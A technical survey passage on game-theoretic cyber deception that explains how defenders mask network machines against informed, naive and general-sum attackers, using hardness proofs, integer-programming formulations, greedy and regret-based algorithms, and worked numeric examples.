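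The argument for a shared disguise also depends on the game being zero-sum. Thakoor and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and report that a shared disguise can be suboptimal without it. Suppose the attacker slightly prefers machine A to machine B, but the defender would lose nothing from an attack on A and 10 from an attack on B. Without a disguise, the attacker chooses A and the defender loses nothing. If the two machines look the same, the defender loses 5 on average.

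### Why finding the best masking is hard

When no shared disguise is available, the defender has to search for the best way to group the machines. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. If each of 20 different machines can take any one of five disguises, there are about 95 trillion combinations.

Schlenker and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, it would also provide a polynomial-time method for a large class of other problems that researchers believe have none. The proof uses a *reduction*, which translates a problem already known to be hard into a masking problem.

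The known problem is Partition. Given a list of positive whole numbers with total 2*r*, it asks whether they can be split into two groups that each add up to *r*. The reduction turns the list into a network with two observed configurations, A and B, and no costs:

- Each number becomes a machine with that value, which can appear as either A or B.
- Two additional machines are each worth −*r*. One can appear only as A and the other only as B.

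The values in this network add up to zero, so the attacker's gain cannot be below zero. If the numbers can be split evenly, the defender assigns disguise A to one half and disguise B to the other. The values behind each disguise then add up to *r* − *r* = 0, and the attacker gains zero.

The converse also holds. Suppose some masking limits the attacker to zero. Then neither disguise has a positive average. Neither has a negative average either, because the whole network adds up to zero and the other disguise's average would have to be positive to balance it. Both totals are therefore zero, so the numbers behind each disguise add up to *r*, which solves Partition.

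The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, so the additional machines are worth −5 each. Putting 1 and 4 behind A, and 2 and 3 behind B, makes both totals zero. The numbers 1, 1 and 4 have no even split, since half their total is 3. The additional machines are now worth −3 each, and the best masking puts both 1s behind A and the 4 behind B. The average behind B is then (4 − 3)/2, so the attacker gains ½. Finding the best masking therefore shows whether the numbers can be split evenly.

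This proof uses only two disguises and no budget, so the restrictions on which machine can take on which disguise are enough to make the problem hard. It is weaker evidence of hardness for networks whose values come from a short scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, because Partition is easy when the numbers are small. A standard technique, dynamic programming, solves it in a time roughly proportional to the length of the list multiplied by its total. Such networks may still be hard to mask for other reasons.

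### Computing the best masking exactly

Computers can still solve moderately sized cases of the problem, even though it is NP-hard. Schlenker and colleagues write it as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which standard software can solve. A MILP is an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers.

Let *u* be the attacker's gain. The defender wants the smallest *u* that is at least as large as the average behind every disguise. Multiplying by the number of machines behind disguise *j* turns this requirement into

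*u* Σᵢ φᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ φᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ.

If no machine uses the disguise, both sides are zero and the constraint has no effect. The left-hand side multiplies two unknowns, *u* and φᵢⱼ, so the constraint is not linear, which makes it difficult to handle.

To remove the product, Schlenker and colleagues first describe the masking one machine at a time. Let σₖⱼ be 1 if machine *k* appears as *j*, and 0 otherwise. They then introduce a variable *z*ₖⱼ to stand for the product *u*σₖⱼ. Let *L* and *H* be the lowest and highest machine values. Since *u* is an average of machine values, it must lie between them. Two pairs of linear constraints force *z*ₖⱼ to have the right value:

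- *L*σₖⱼ ≤ *z*ₖⱼ ≤ *H*σₖⱼ
- *u* − (1 − σₖⱼ)*H* ≤ *z*ₖⱼ ≤ *u* − (1 − σₖⱼ)*L*

If σₖⱼ is 0, the first pair makes *z*ₖⱼ zero, and the second pair holds automatically because *u* is between *L* and *H*. If σₖⱼ is 1, the second pair makes *z*ₖⱼ equal to *u*, and the first pair holds automatically. The requirement for each disguise is now linear:

Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ ≥ Σₖ σₖⱼ*v*ₖ,

where *v*ₖ is the value of machine *k*. In the three-machine example, if machine 2 looks like machine 1, the constraint for "Linux with Tomcat" is 2*u* ≥ 10 and the one for "Windows with Tomcat" is *u* ≥ 6. The smallest *u* that meets both is 6, as before.

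This conversion adds one variable and four constraints to the program for every pairing of a machine with an observed configuration, so a network with 20 machines and 20 observed configurations needs 400 more variables and 1,600 more constraints.

Schlenker's thesis avoids the conversion by guessing *u*. Once *u* is fixed, the original constraint is already linear, and the software only has to determine whether any masking holds the attacker to that number. The search, called bisection, starts with the range between the average machine value and the highest, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the answer. It repeats this until the range is as narrow as the defender requires. In the three-machine example, the range starts at 5.33 to 10. A suitable masking exists for the first midpoint, 7.67, and for the next, 6.5, but not for the third, 5.92, so the answer lies between 5.92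 and 6.5.

### The greedy minimax algorithm

Schlenker and colleagues also developed a faster method that may miss the best masking. Their greedy minimax algorithm assigns disguises one machine at a time, and each time chooses the option that looks best at that point:

1. Find the cheapest feasible disguise for each machine, and add up these costs to get the least that masking the network can cost.
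2. Put the machines in a random order.
3. Take the next machine and list its feasible disguises. Leave out any that would use up money needed to give every remaining machine its cheapest disguise.
4. For each disguise still on the list, calculate what the highest average behind any disguise would be, counting only the machines placed so far. Choose the disguise that makes this figure lowest, and break ties at random.
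5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every machine has a disguise, then record the attacker's expected gain.
6. Start again from step 2 with a new random order. After a set number of orders, keep the best masking found.

The order matters because the algorithm never revises an assignment. Schlenker shows this with four machines worth 1, 2, 30 and 40. Disguise A can cover all but the last, and disguise B can cover all but the first. There are no costs. If the algorithm takes the machines in ascending order of value, it makes these choices:

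| Value of the next machine | Highest average if it takes A | Highest average if it takes B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Infeasible | A |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | A |
| 30 | 11 | 30 | A |
| 40 | Infeasible | 40 | B |

The most valuable machine ends up alone behind B, so the attacker gains 40, the same as with no masking. The best masking pairs the machine worth 40 with the one worth 2, and the machine worth 30 with the one worth 1, which limits the attacker's gain to 21. The algorithm doesn't find this masking because it uses up the low-value machines before it reaches the one worth 40. It does find it if it takes the machines in the order 40, 1, 2, 30.

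The loss from a bad order can grow with the size of the network. In another of Schlenker's examples, one machine is worth 2,000, one is worth 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing. The best masking gives the nearly worthless machines the same disguise as the most valuable one. If the algorithm takes the machine worth 1 first and the machine worth 2,000 last, it groups the nearly worthless machines with the machine worth 1 instead. In a network of 20 machines, the attacker then gains 2,000 instead of about 105.

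Schlenker notes that the number of such orders grows exponentially, which is why the algorithm tries many of them. Repetition works very well in this example, though. Any order that begins with the machine worth 2,000 leads to the best masking, because each nearly worthless machine then lowers the highest average by joining that machine. With 20 machines, a random order has a 1 in 20 chance of beginning that way, so 1,000 orders are almost certain to include one that does.

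Schlenker and colleagues also tried a "soft" version of their algorithm, which usually picks the disguise that looks best but sometimes picks another, so it can reach maskings that the original never considers. In a test with 20 machines and 20 observed configurations, one setting of the soft version beat the original when both tried 8,000 or 16,000 orders. A setting that made the choices almost random did much worse.

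### How well the algorithms performed

Schlenker and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated networks, averaging each result over 30 of them. They drew machine values uniformly from 1 to 10 and disguise costs uniformly from 1 to 100. They chose at random which true configurations each disguise could cover, and set the budget between the minimum and maximum possible cost of masking the network. According to an earlier version of their paper, each network had 50 possible true configurations.

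The first test used 15 machines and between 10 and 20 observed configurations. The greedy algorithm, with 1,000 random orders, always finished in under a second, while the time to solve the MILP rose steeply with the number of observed configurations. The attacker gained slightly more under the greedy maskings than under the optimal ones. The difference was smallest with 12 observed configurations (1.76%) and largest with 16 (3.40%).

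A second test counted how often the greedy algorithm found an optimal masking:

| Observed configurations | 10 machines: optimal results out of 30 | 10 machines: average loss | 20 machines: optimal results out of 30 | 20 machines: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0% | 30 | 0% |
| 4 | 29 | 0.092% | 28 | 0.028% |
| 6 | 29 | 0.015% | 17 | 0.615% |
| 8 | 29 | 0.028% | 12 | 1.91% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.512% | 9 | 3.18% |
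| **Total** | **142 of 150** | | **96 of 150** | |

With 20 machines, the algorithm found an optimal masking in 96 cases and missed it in 54. (The paper's text gives 96 as the number of failures, but the counts in its table add up to 96 successes.) As the number of observed configurations grew, the number of networks solved optimally fell from all 30 to 9. The average losses include the networks that the algorithm solved optimally, so the average loss on the others was larger, at roughly 4.5% in the hardest setting.

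Schlenker's thesis reports a further test with 20 observed configurations and between 10 and 20 machines. The greedy algorithm's loss ranged from 1.68% to 5.93%. Bisection took less than 10 seconds in every case, while the converted MILP became much slower as the number of machines grew. Since bisection comes within a chosen margin of the optimum, a defender with a network this small has little reason to accept the greedy algorithm's larger loss. The greedy algorithm would be more useful on networks too large for bisection, but these tests included no more than 20 machines.

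The tests probably made the greedy algorithm look better than it would on some real networks, because every machine was worth between 1 and 10. In that range, even a poor masking can't be many times worse than the best one. The algorithm's worst failures occur when one machine is worth far more than the rest, as a central database might be.

The tests also compared the algorithms only with one another, not with an undisguised network. The floor gives a rough idea of how much masking could have helped. Among 15 machines with values drawn from this range, the most valuable is worth about 9.4 on average and a typical machine is worth 5.5, so even perfect masking could have cut the informed attacker's expected gain by only about 40% on average.

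### One attack on an unchanging network

The game ends after the attacker has chosen one machine. Schlenker and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can attack several and that this would affect the defender's best choice. The three-machine example shows how. Suppose the attacker can make two attacks and sees the result of the first before choosing the second. Under the best masking for a single attack, machines 1 and 2 look alike. The attacker should attack one of that pair first:

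- Half the time the attacker hits machine 1 and gains 10. They then attack machine 3, for a total of 16.
- Half the time the attacker hits machine 2 and gains nothing. They now know which machine is worth 10 and attack it, for a total of 10.

The average is 13. If machine 2 looks like machine 3 instead, the attacker's best plan also yields 13 on average, so the masking that was clearly better against one attack has no advantage against two. Masking still helps against two attacks, which would yield 16 on the undisguised network. An attacker with three attempts would take 16 whatever the defender did.

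In this game, a single attack also always gives the attacker the machine's true value. Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation in *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, because an attacker misled by a disguise may use an exploit that doesn't work on the machine. The game may therefore understate the benefit of disguises when the attacker has to choose an exploit in advance.

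The assumption of an unchanging network matters because administrators add and remove machines. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what such a change can reveal. An attacker knows that two of three machines have one true configuration and the third has another, but not which is which. If the defender removes a machine and the attacker then learns that both remaining machines have the first configuration, the attacker can infer that the removed machine had the other.

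Changing a disguise can also give away information. In the three-machine example, only machine 2, which is worthless, can appear as either Linux or Windows. An attacker who scans twice and sees a machine switch from Linux to Windows therefore knows it is machine 2. A defender who recalculates the best masking whenever the network changes could reveal more than the game accounts for, because the attacker in the game sees only one masking.

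The payoffs are a further simplification. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, criticise the game for using predefined values without connecting them to measures of vulnerability or financial loss. The results of the random tests depend on those values, but the floor and the hardness proof do not. An administrator using the game still has to assign a value to every machine, and errors in those values can change which masking is best. In the three-machine example, if machine 3 were worth 12 instead of 6, the defender should make machine 2 look like machine 3 instead of machine 1. A defender who still believed the value was 6 would choose the wrong masking and lose 12 instead of 10.

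## Attackers who know less or want something else

The Cyber Deception Game assumes that the attacker knows the masking scheme and gains exactly what the defender loses. Many intruders fit neither assumption. A criminal who scans thousands of networks probably has no inside knowledge of any one of them, and may want computing power rather than the customer records the administrator most wants to protect. If the defender can predict which systems such a criminal will attack, a masking designed for the informed attacker may protect the network much less than one based on that prediction.

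### An attacker with fixed preferences

Schlenker and colleagues also analyse a *naive attacker*, who gives each observed configuration a fixed value and attacks the highest-valued one on the network. The masking scheme doesn't affect these values, and the defender knows them. For example, the attacker might rate each apparent configuration by the flaws listed for it in the public National Vulnerability Database, kept by the US standards agency NIST, and the defender can look up the same entries.

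In the three-machine example, machine 1 (worth 10) can appear only as Linux with Tomcat, and machine 3 (worth 6) only as Windows with Tomcat. So the defender decides only how machine 2, which is worthless, looks. The table gives the attacker's expected gain, which is also the defender's loss.

| Machine 2 appears as | Naive attacker who prefers Windows | Naive attacker who prefers Linux | Informed attacker |
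|---|---|---|---|
| Linux with Tomcat | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Windows with Tomcat | 3 | 10 | 10 |

If the naive attacker prefers Windows, the defender should make machine 2 look like machine 3, which cuts the loss from 6 to 3. No masking can reduce the loss to an informed attacker below the average machine value of 16/3. The loss of 3 depends on the attacker's ignorance, because an informed attacker facing the same layout would attack machine 1, now the only machine that appears to run Linux, and gain 10.

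### Finding the best masking without a budget

A naive attacker attacks only one observed configuration, so the defender has to decide which one that should be and put machines of low value behind it. When disguises cost nothing, Schlenker and colleagues' algorithm does this as follows:

1. Rank the observed configurations from the attacker's favourite to the least liked.
2. Take the next configuration on the list and call it *j*. The attacker will choose *j* only if no machine shows a configuration they like better. If some machine can take on only configurations that the attacker prefers to *j*, then neither *j* nor anything below it can work, so stop.
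3. Put behind *j* every machine that has no less attractive configuration available.
4. List the machines that could appear either as *j* or as something the attacker likes less. Starting with the least valuable, add each one to *j* as long as its value is no higher than the average so far. If step 3 put no machine behind *j*, use only the least valuable machine on this list.
5. Give all the other machines configurations that the attacker likes less than *j*, and record the average value behind *j*.
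6. Return to step 2. At the end, keep the masking with the lowest average.

Suppose a machine worth 8 has to appear as *j*, and machines worth 1, 4 and 7 could. Adding the machine worth 1 lowers the average value of the machines that appear as *j* from 8 to 4.5, and adding the one worth 4 lowers it to 4.33. Adding the one worth 7 would raise the average, so the defender gives that machine another disguise. If no machine has to appear as *j*, the defender can use a single worthless machine as bait and lose nothing.

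Schlenker and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds the best masking in polynomial time. Against an informed attacker, the problem is NP-hard even with two disguises and no costs, because that attacker might attack any group of machines, so the defender has to keep every group's average low. Against a naive attacker, only the average for the machines disguised as *j* matters, and the defender can lower it one machine at a time.

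### Why a budget makes the problem hard

When disguises cost money, each one the defender buys leaves less for the others. Schlenker and colleagues prove that the defender's problem then becomes NP-hard, by a reduction from the knapsack problem. The task in that problem is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

The reduction uses two observed configurations, A and B, and a naive attacker who prefers A:

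- Each item becomes a machine worth the item's value. It can appear as A for free, or as B at a cost equal to the item's weight.
- The weight limit becomes the defender's budget.
- One additional machine has a negative value, −*V*, and can appear only as A.

Because of the additional machine, configuration A is always in use, and the attacker always attacks it. The defender therefore wants to move as much value as possible from A to B within the budget, which is the knapsack problem.

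For example, suppose three machines are worth 4, 5 and 6, disguising them as B costs 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and the budget is 7. Disguising the most valuable machine would use 5 and leave too little for either of the others. The best choice is to disguise the first two, which removes 9 of the total value of 15 and leaves 6 behind A. The average behind A, including the additional machine, can therefore be negative if *V* is 7 but not if *V* is 6. Someone who could quickly find the best masking for any *V* could find this turning point in a few trials and so solve the knapsack problem.

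Like Partition, knapsack is easy when the numbers are small, so the proof is little evidence that the problem is hard for networks whose costs and values come from a short scale. Schlenker and colleagues solve the problem exactly by fixing the number of machines behind *j*. Minimizing the average is then the same as minimizing the total, which is linear, so they can use a mixed-integer linear program. They solve one such program for each possible number of machines.

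### Each defence against the other attacker

Schlenker and colleagues then tested each defence against the attacker it was not built for, using random networks of 5 to 20 machines with ten observed configurations. Against the informed attacker, the masking built for that attacker did significantly better than the one built for a naive attacker, except on networks of five machines. Against the naive attacker, the masking built for the naive attacker produced a much lower loss. The other masking protected groups of machines that this attacker would never attack.

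The test shows that the defender can lose a lot by either overestimating or underestimating the attacker's knowledge. It doesn't show the effect of a mistake about the attacker's preferences, because the naive attacker in the test had exactly the preferences that the defender had planned for. In the three-machine example, if the defender expects an attacker who prefers Windows but faces one who prefers Linux, the loss is 10, the same as against an informed attacker.

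### Learning preferences from attacks

An attacker's preferences may depend on which exploits they have, and no public database lists those. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates preferences from the attacker's past choices.

The model describes each machine by a set of features, such as its operating system, its open ports and the time it takes to answer a probe. Each feature has an actual value and an observed value, both between 0 and 1. The defender can change the observed values at a cost and within limits. For instance, a machine that appears to run Linux can't also appear to offer ActiveX, a Windows technology. The defender's loss from an attack on machine *i* is *u*ᵢ, a number between −1 and 1 that does not depend on how the machine looks.

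The attacker gives each machine a score based on its observed features. In the main version of the model, the score of machine *i* is

*f*(*x*ᵢ) = exp(Σₖ *w*ₖ*x*ᵢₖ),

where *x*ᵢₖ is the observed value of feature *k* and the weight *w*ₖ measures how much that feature attracts the attacker. The probability of an attack on machine *i* is its score divided by the sum of all the machines' scores. If "runs Windows" has a weight of 0.69, a machine that appears to run Windows is about twice as likely to be attacked as an otherwise identical machine that does not, because exp(0.69) is about 2. Schlenker and colleagues' naive attacker always attacks the favourite, whereas this attacker sometimes picks a less attractive machine.

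The defender can recover the weights by comparing how often the attacker chooses two machines, *s* and *t*. Dividing one attack probability by the other cancels the sum of the scores, and taking the logarithm gives

ln(*P*ₛ/*P*ₜ) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*ₛₖ − *x*ₜₖ).

The observed attacks provide an estimate of the left-hand side, so each arrangement of features gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With *m* features, *m* suitable arrangements are enough to solve for all the weights. The simplest design makes the two machines identical except for one feature, and uses a different feature each time. If the machine with the feature receives 60 attacks and the other receives 30, the estimated weight is ln(60/30) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

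Shi and colleagues prove that the number of attacks needed grows only polynomially. Let *n* be the number of machines, ρ the smallest probability of attack on any machine, ε the permitted relative error in the scores, and δ the permitted chance of failure. With the simple design, the number of attacks that is sufficient for each arrangement is proportional to

(*m*⁴/(ρε²)) · log(*nm*/δ).

This can still be a very large number. With 12 features and both ρ and ε equal to 0.1, the first factor alone is about 20 million. In simulations, Shi and colleagues found that far fewer attacks were enough to produce a fairly accurate score, but few organisations will have even thousands of comparable attacks on record. The researchers suggest collecting more with a *honeynet*, a network of decoys where attacks do no real damage. This assumes that intruders who attack the decoys have the same preferences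 as those who attack the real network.

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can also mislead it by attacking targets the attacker would not normally choose. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the simple design, the scores stay within a relative error of 3ε if the attacker alters at most a fraction ερ/(4*m*) of the attacks. In the example with 12 features, that is one attack in 4,800. The proof does not cover larger fractions. In *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, Nguyen and Xu study attackers who exploit a learning defender by behaving as if they had different preferences.

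### Planning against the learned preferences

After learning the scores, the defender must choose the observed features that minimise the expected loss. Shi and colleagues use another reduction from knapsack to show that this is also NP-hard, even with a single yes-or-no feature. Without a budget or limits on what each machine can show, a greedy algorithm finds the best choice quickly. For the general problem, they approximate the exponential score with straight line segments and use bisection to search for the lowest achievable loss. This method handled up to 200 machines, while a version without bisection could not handle more than 20.

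They also combined the two stages on simulated networks of up to 20 machines. The defender's expected loss was less than 10% higher than it would have been with full knowledge of the attacker. When the simulated attackers used a small neural network to score machines, the defender needed more data to come close to the optimum. These simulations favour the defender because the attackers chose machines using the kind of score that the defender was trying to learn.

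A case study of a credit bureau's network used attackers with a different decision rule. The network has ten machines:

| Machines | Loss from an attack on each | Actual features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mail servers | 0.1 | Windows, mail, NetBIOS |
| 1 web server | 0.2 | Windows, web |
| 2 application servers | 0.3 | Windows, SQL, NetBIOS |
| 3 database servers | 0.4 | Linux, SQL, mail, Samba |
| 2 database servers | 0.8 | Linux, SQL, mail, Samba |

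Each attacker has a list of requirements and picks at random among the machines that appear to meet the most of them. One attacker is a stealthy data thief who looks for Linux, SQL (a database service) and a mail service. The other wants to add machines to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and looks for Windows and NetBIOS (a networking service). The defender has a budget of 10. Changing the apparent operating system uses 5 of it, and changing any other feature uses 1 or 2.

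Against the data thief, the best plan uses the whole budget to make one mail server appear to run Linux and SQL and to hide the mail service on the two most valuable database servers. The thief then chooses among that mail server and the three less valuable database servers, so the expected loss falls from 0.56 to 0.325. Against the botnet builder, the defender only has to hide NetBIOS on the two application servers, which uses 2 units of the budget and cuts the loss from 0.2 to 0.1.

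The list of machines is detailed enough to calculate how each disguise would perform against other attackers. The last column below adds an informed attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. The last row adds the best masking against that attacker, which uses the whole budget to make one mail server look exactly like a database server.

| Disguise | Data thief | Botnet builder | Informed attacker |
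|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Built for the data thief | 0.325 | 0.233 | 0.80 |
| Built for the botnet builder | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Built for the informed attacker | 0.483 | 0.233 | 0.483 |

Against an attacker who knows the scheme, the disguise designed for the data thief would make the network less safe than no disguise. Without a disguise, the five database servers look the same, so the attacker can't pick out the two most valuable ones. Hiding the mail service on only those two makes them recognisable.

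Shi and colleagues note that their model can make the attacker somewhat suspicious, for example by giving a low score to a machine that looks too good to be true. However, the score depends only on how a machine looks, so the model can't represent an attacker who works out what the defender has put behind each disguise.

### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

Thakoor and colleagues keep the informed attacker but drop the zero-sum assumption. An attacker may want money while the defender cares most about national security, and the attacker's preferences may depend on the exploits they have. In this general-sum version, which they later called a *Cyber Camouflage Game*, each true configuration has one value for the attacker and another for the defender. A higher value for the defender means a smaller loss if a machine with that configuration is attacked.

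Their example with six machines and a budget of 7 shows why this matters:

| True configuration | Number of machines | Value to attacker | Value to defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The attacker most wants the machine with configuration 4, which is also the machine the defender least minds losing. Under the feasibility limits and the budget, the defender can choose only whether to make this machine look like the two machines with configuration 2 or like the one with configuration 3.

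| Configuration 4 looks like | Attacker's best target | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 2 | Configuration 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Configuration 3 | The pair that look alike | 8 | 9 |

Both players do better under the second masking. A defender who treated the game as zero-sum and tried to minimise the attacker's payoff would choose the first masking and get a payoff of 8 instead of 9.

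In a zero-sum game, a masking that limits the informed attacker also limits every less informed attacker. The defender loses this guarantee in a general-sum game, because an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender. For example, an attacker who wrongly chose the machines with configuration 2 would leave the defender with only 2 under the second masking. The first masking leaves the defender with at least 5 on average, whichever target the attacker chooses.

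Finding the best masking also becomes harder. In the zero-sum game, a defender with no budget or feasibility limits can give every machine the same disguise. In a later paper, Thakoor and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard in the general-sum game, even without those limits.

Methods for leader–follower games often combine both players' choices into a single program, which works when the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Thakoor and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender, so they let the attacker choose any target whose value is within a tiny margin of the best. Their program marks all such targets and uses the one that is worst for the defender. If the margin is small enough, the result is the same as for an attacker who always chooses a best target. They convert the program into a mixed-integer linear program and speed it up with constraints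 that rule out equivalent arrangements, such as two that differ only by swapping identical machines.

### Uncertainty about the attacker's values

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's values could choose the masking with the smallest worst-case loss. Thakoor and colleagues propose a less cautious alternative, *minimax regret*, in which the defender chooses the masking with the smallest worst-case regret. A masking's regret is how much more the defender loses with it than with the masking that would have been best against the actual attacker.

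The two rules can disagree. Suppose the defender has two maskings to choose from and faces one of two attackers:

| | Loss if attacker wants data | Loss if attacker wants computing power | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking X | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Masking Y | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

A defender who plans for the worst case chooses X, because its largest loss is 6 and Y's is 7. Under minimax regret, the defender chooses Y, because the loss is only 2 greater than with X if the attacker wants computing power, whereas choosing X makes the loss 5 greater than with Y if the attacker wants data.

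In practice the attacker could have any of infinitely many sets of values, so the defender can't list them all. Thakoor and colleagues give an algorithm for a related game in which attacks can fail. They assume that the attacker ranks the true configurations in the right order but may overrate the less valuable ones relative to the most valuable. The algorithm starts with a short list of test cases, each pairing a possible set of values with a rival masking. It finds the masking with the smallest maximum regret over this list, then searches all the possible values for the case in which that masking has the most regret. It adds this case to the list and repeats. The first step gives a lower bound on the smallest achievable maximum regret and the second gives an upper bound. The algorithm stops when the bounds meet.

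In simulations with four populations of attackers, this method always reduced worst-case regret, by up to 40% compared with planning for a perfectly rational attacker and by up to 30% compared with planning for a model fitted to past attacks. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (2023) also uses worst-case regret, to place sensors against an attacker who may have any of several goals.

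### Planning for the worst case or for a predicted attacker

The choice depends partly on how confident the defender is in the prediction. In the three-machine example, suppose there is a probability *q* that the attacker is naive and prefers Windows, and that otherwise the attacker is informed. The defender loses 3*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 7*q* on average if machine 2 looks like Windows, and always loses 6 if it looks like Linux. The defender should rely on the prediction only if *q* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If the most valuable machine were worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 94%, because an informed attacker would gain 100 when machine 2 looks like Windows but only 50 on average when it looks like Linux.

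The benefit of fitting a defence to attackers' past choices also depends on how similar the attackers are, because a single fitted model describes an average attacker, who may resemble few of the real ones. Thakoor and colleagues simulated attackers who undervalue large gains to different degrees, and compared a fitted defence with one that assumes perfect rationality. When the attackers were similar and the undervaluation was strong, the fitted defence reduced the average loss from 2.71 to 2.18. When the attackers varied widely and the undervaluation was mostly mild, it increased the loss from 2.89 to 3.09.

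Predicting attackers' behaviour is most promising against automated campaigns that hit many networks in the same way, since these leave plenty of data and their operators have little reason to study one administrator's disguises. It is riskier against an intruder who has targeted a particular organisation and may have help from an insider. A new exploit can also suddenly change attackers' preferences, and Shi and colleagues advise defenders to relearn them after any such change.

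A defender can sometimes protect against one kind of attacker without weakening protection against another. In the credit bureau's network, hiding NetBIOS on the application servers halves the loss to the botnet builder and leaves the other two attackers' results unchanged. Checking a proposed disguise is easy even when finding the best one is hard, because the defender only has to calculate the average loss behind each observed configuration. An administrator can therefore check a disguise built for a predicted attacker before using it, and reject it if it would give an informed attacker a much better target.

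## Disguises that are randomised or change over time

Schlenker and colleagues restrict the defender to one fixed masking. A defender who picks one of several maskings at random may do better against an informed attacker, provided the attacker can't see which one was picked.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how randomising can help a defender, from a game about placing sensors. The defender has one perfect sensor and two routes to guard, each leading to a different target. Each undetected attack is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and each detected attack is worth −1 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. An attacker who sees the sensor uses the other route, so the defender gets −1. If the defender instead places the sensor by a coin toss that the attacker can't see, attacking along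 either route is worth 1 to the attacker on average. The attacker therefore uses both routes, the sensor detects one of the two attacks, and the defender gets 0.

In a masking game, a scan can reveal the draw. In the three-machine example, the number of machines that appear to run Linux shows which masking the defender chose, so randomising would not help. It can help when different maskings look the same from outside. Suppose a network has four machines and two disguises, A and B:

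| Value of machine | Can appear as |
|---|---|
| 10 | A |
| 10 | B |
| 6 | A or B |
| 0 | A or B |

The best fixed masking gives the last two machines different disguises. The average value is then 8 behind one disguise and 5 behind the other, so the informed attacker gains 8. If the defender instead tosses a coin to decide which of the two machines appears as A, the scan still shows two machines under each disguise. An attacker who knows only the probabilities expects to gain 6.5 from attacking either disguise. This is the average value of the network, and no masking, fixed or randomised, can bring the attacker's expected gain below it. If an insider leaks the result of the toss, the attacker gains 8, the same as under the best fixed masking.

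### Hiding individual features

Wu, Kamhoua and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games*, let the defender randomise and also change what each player chooses. The defender can hide a machine's features but not falsify them. The attacker chooses an exploit instead of a machine, because an automated exploit can hit every vulnerable machine at once. The game has four steps:

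1. Chance determines each machine's features, such as its operating system, applications, versions and open ports. Both players know the probabilities, but only the defender sees the result.
2. The defender chooses which features of each machine to hide, at a cost for each.
3. The attacker sees the remaining features, and which ones the defender has hidden, and picks one exploit.
4. The exploit compromises every machine that meets all its requirements. The attacker gains the total value of these machines, and the defender loses that amount plus the cost of masking.

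Wu and colleagues look for a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's on average, given what that player knows. Apart from the masking cost, which the attacker's choice doesn't affect, the players' interests are exactly opposed. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore also the best one to commit to in advance against an attacker who knows the masking probabilities but not the hidden values.

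An attacker can learn something from a defender's decision to hide information. Suppose a single machine runs Windows with probability 2/3 and Linux with probability 1/3. The attacker has one exploit for each system, a successful attack is worth 1, and hiding the operating system lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1.

| Rule for hiding the operating system | Loss to attacks | Masking cost | Total |
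|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only if it is Windows | 1 | 0.067 | 1.067 |
| Only if it is Linux | 1 | 0.033 | 1.033 |
| Always | 0.667 | 0.1 | 0.767 |
| Always if Linux, half the time if Windows | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.733 |

If the defender hides only one system, the attacker can infer which one it is from the missing information. Under the last rule, a hidden system is equally likely to be Windows or Linux, so the attacker has an even chance of choosing the wrong exploit.

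Under the last rule, the defender loses as much to attacks as by always hiding the system, but the rule costs less. In general, no rule in this game reduces the loss to attacks more than hiding everything does, because an attacker can ignore any feature that the defender leaves visible. Randomising is useful because it lets the defender hide only as much as needed to keep the loss that low.

### Why the exact solution is impractical

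A machine with *n* yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ possible configurations, and the defender can mask each in 2ⁿ ways. A full defence strategy therefore needs a probability for each of the 4ⁿ pairs of configuration and mask, which is more than a trillion for 20 features. The attacker may find each feature present, absent or hidden, so there are 3ⁿ possible observations, and a complete attack plan assigns an exploit to each. With six features and two exploits, there are 729 observations and 2⁷²⁹ plans. For several machines, *n* is the total number of features on all of them.

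In principle, a linear program can solve the game. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of configuration *x*, *v*(*x*) its value, *c*(*y*) the cost of mask *y*, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the defender uses mask *y* on configuration *x*. The defender minimises

*u* + Σₓ *p*(*x*) Σ_y *q*(*y*|*x*)*c*(*y*),

where *u* is the attacker's gain. For each of the attacker's plans *z*, the program includes the constraint

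*u* ≥ Σₓ *p*(*x*) Σ_y *q*(*y*|*x*)*v*(*x*)*w*(*z*, *x*, *y*).

Here *w* is 1 if the exploit that the plan selects for the features left visible works on the machine, and 0 if not. The probabilities *q*(*y*|*x*) must also add up to 1 for each configuration.

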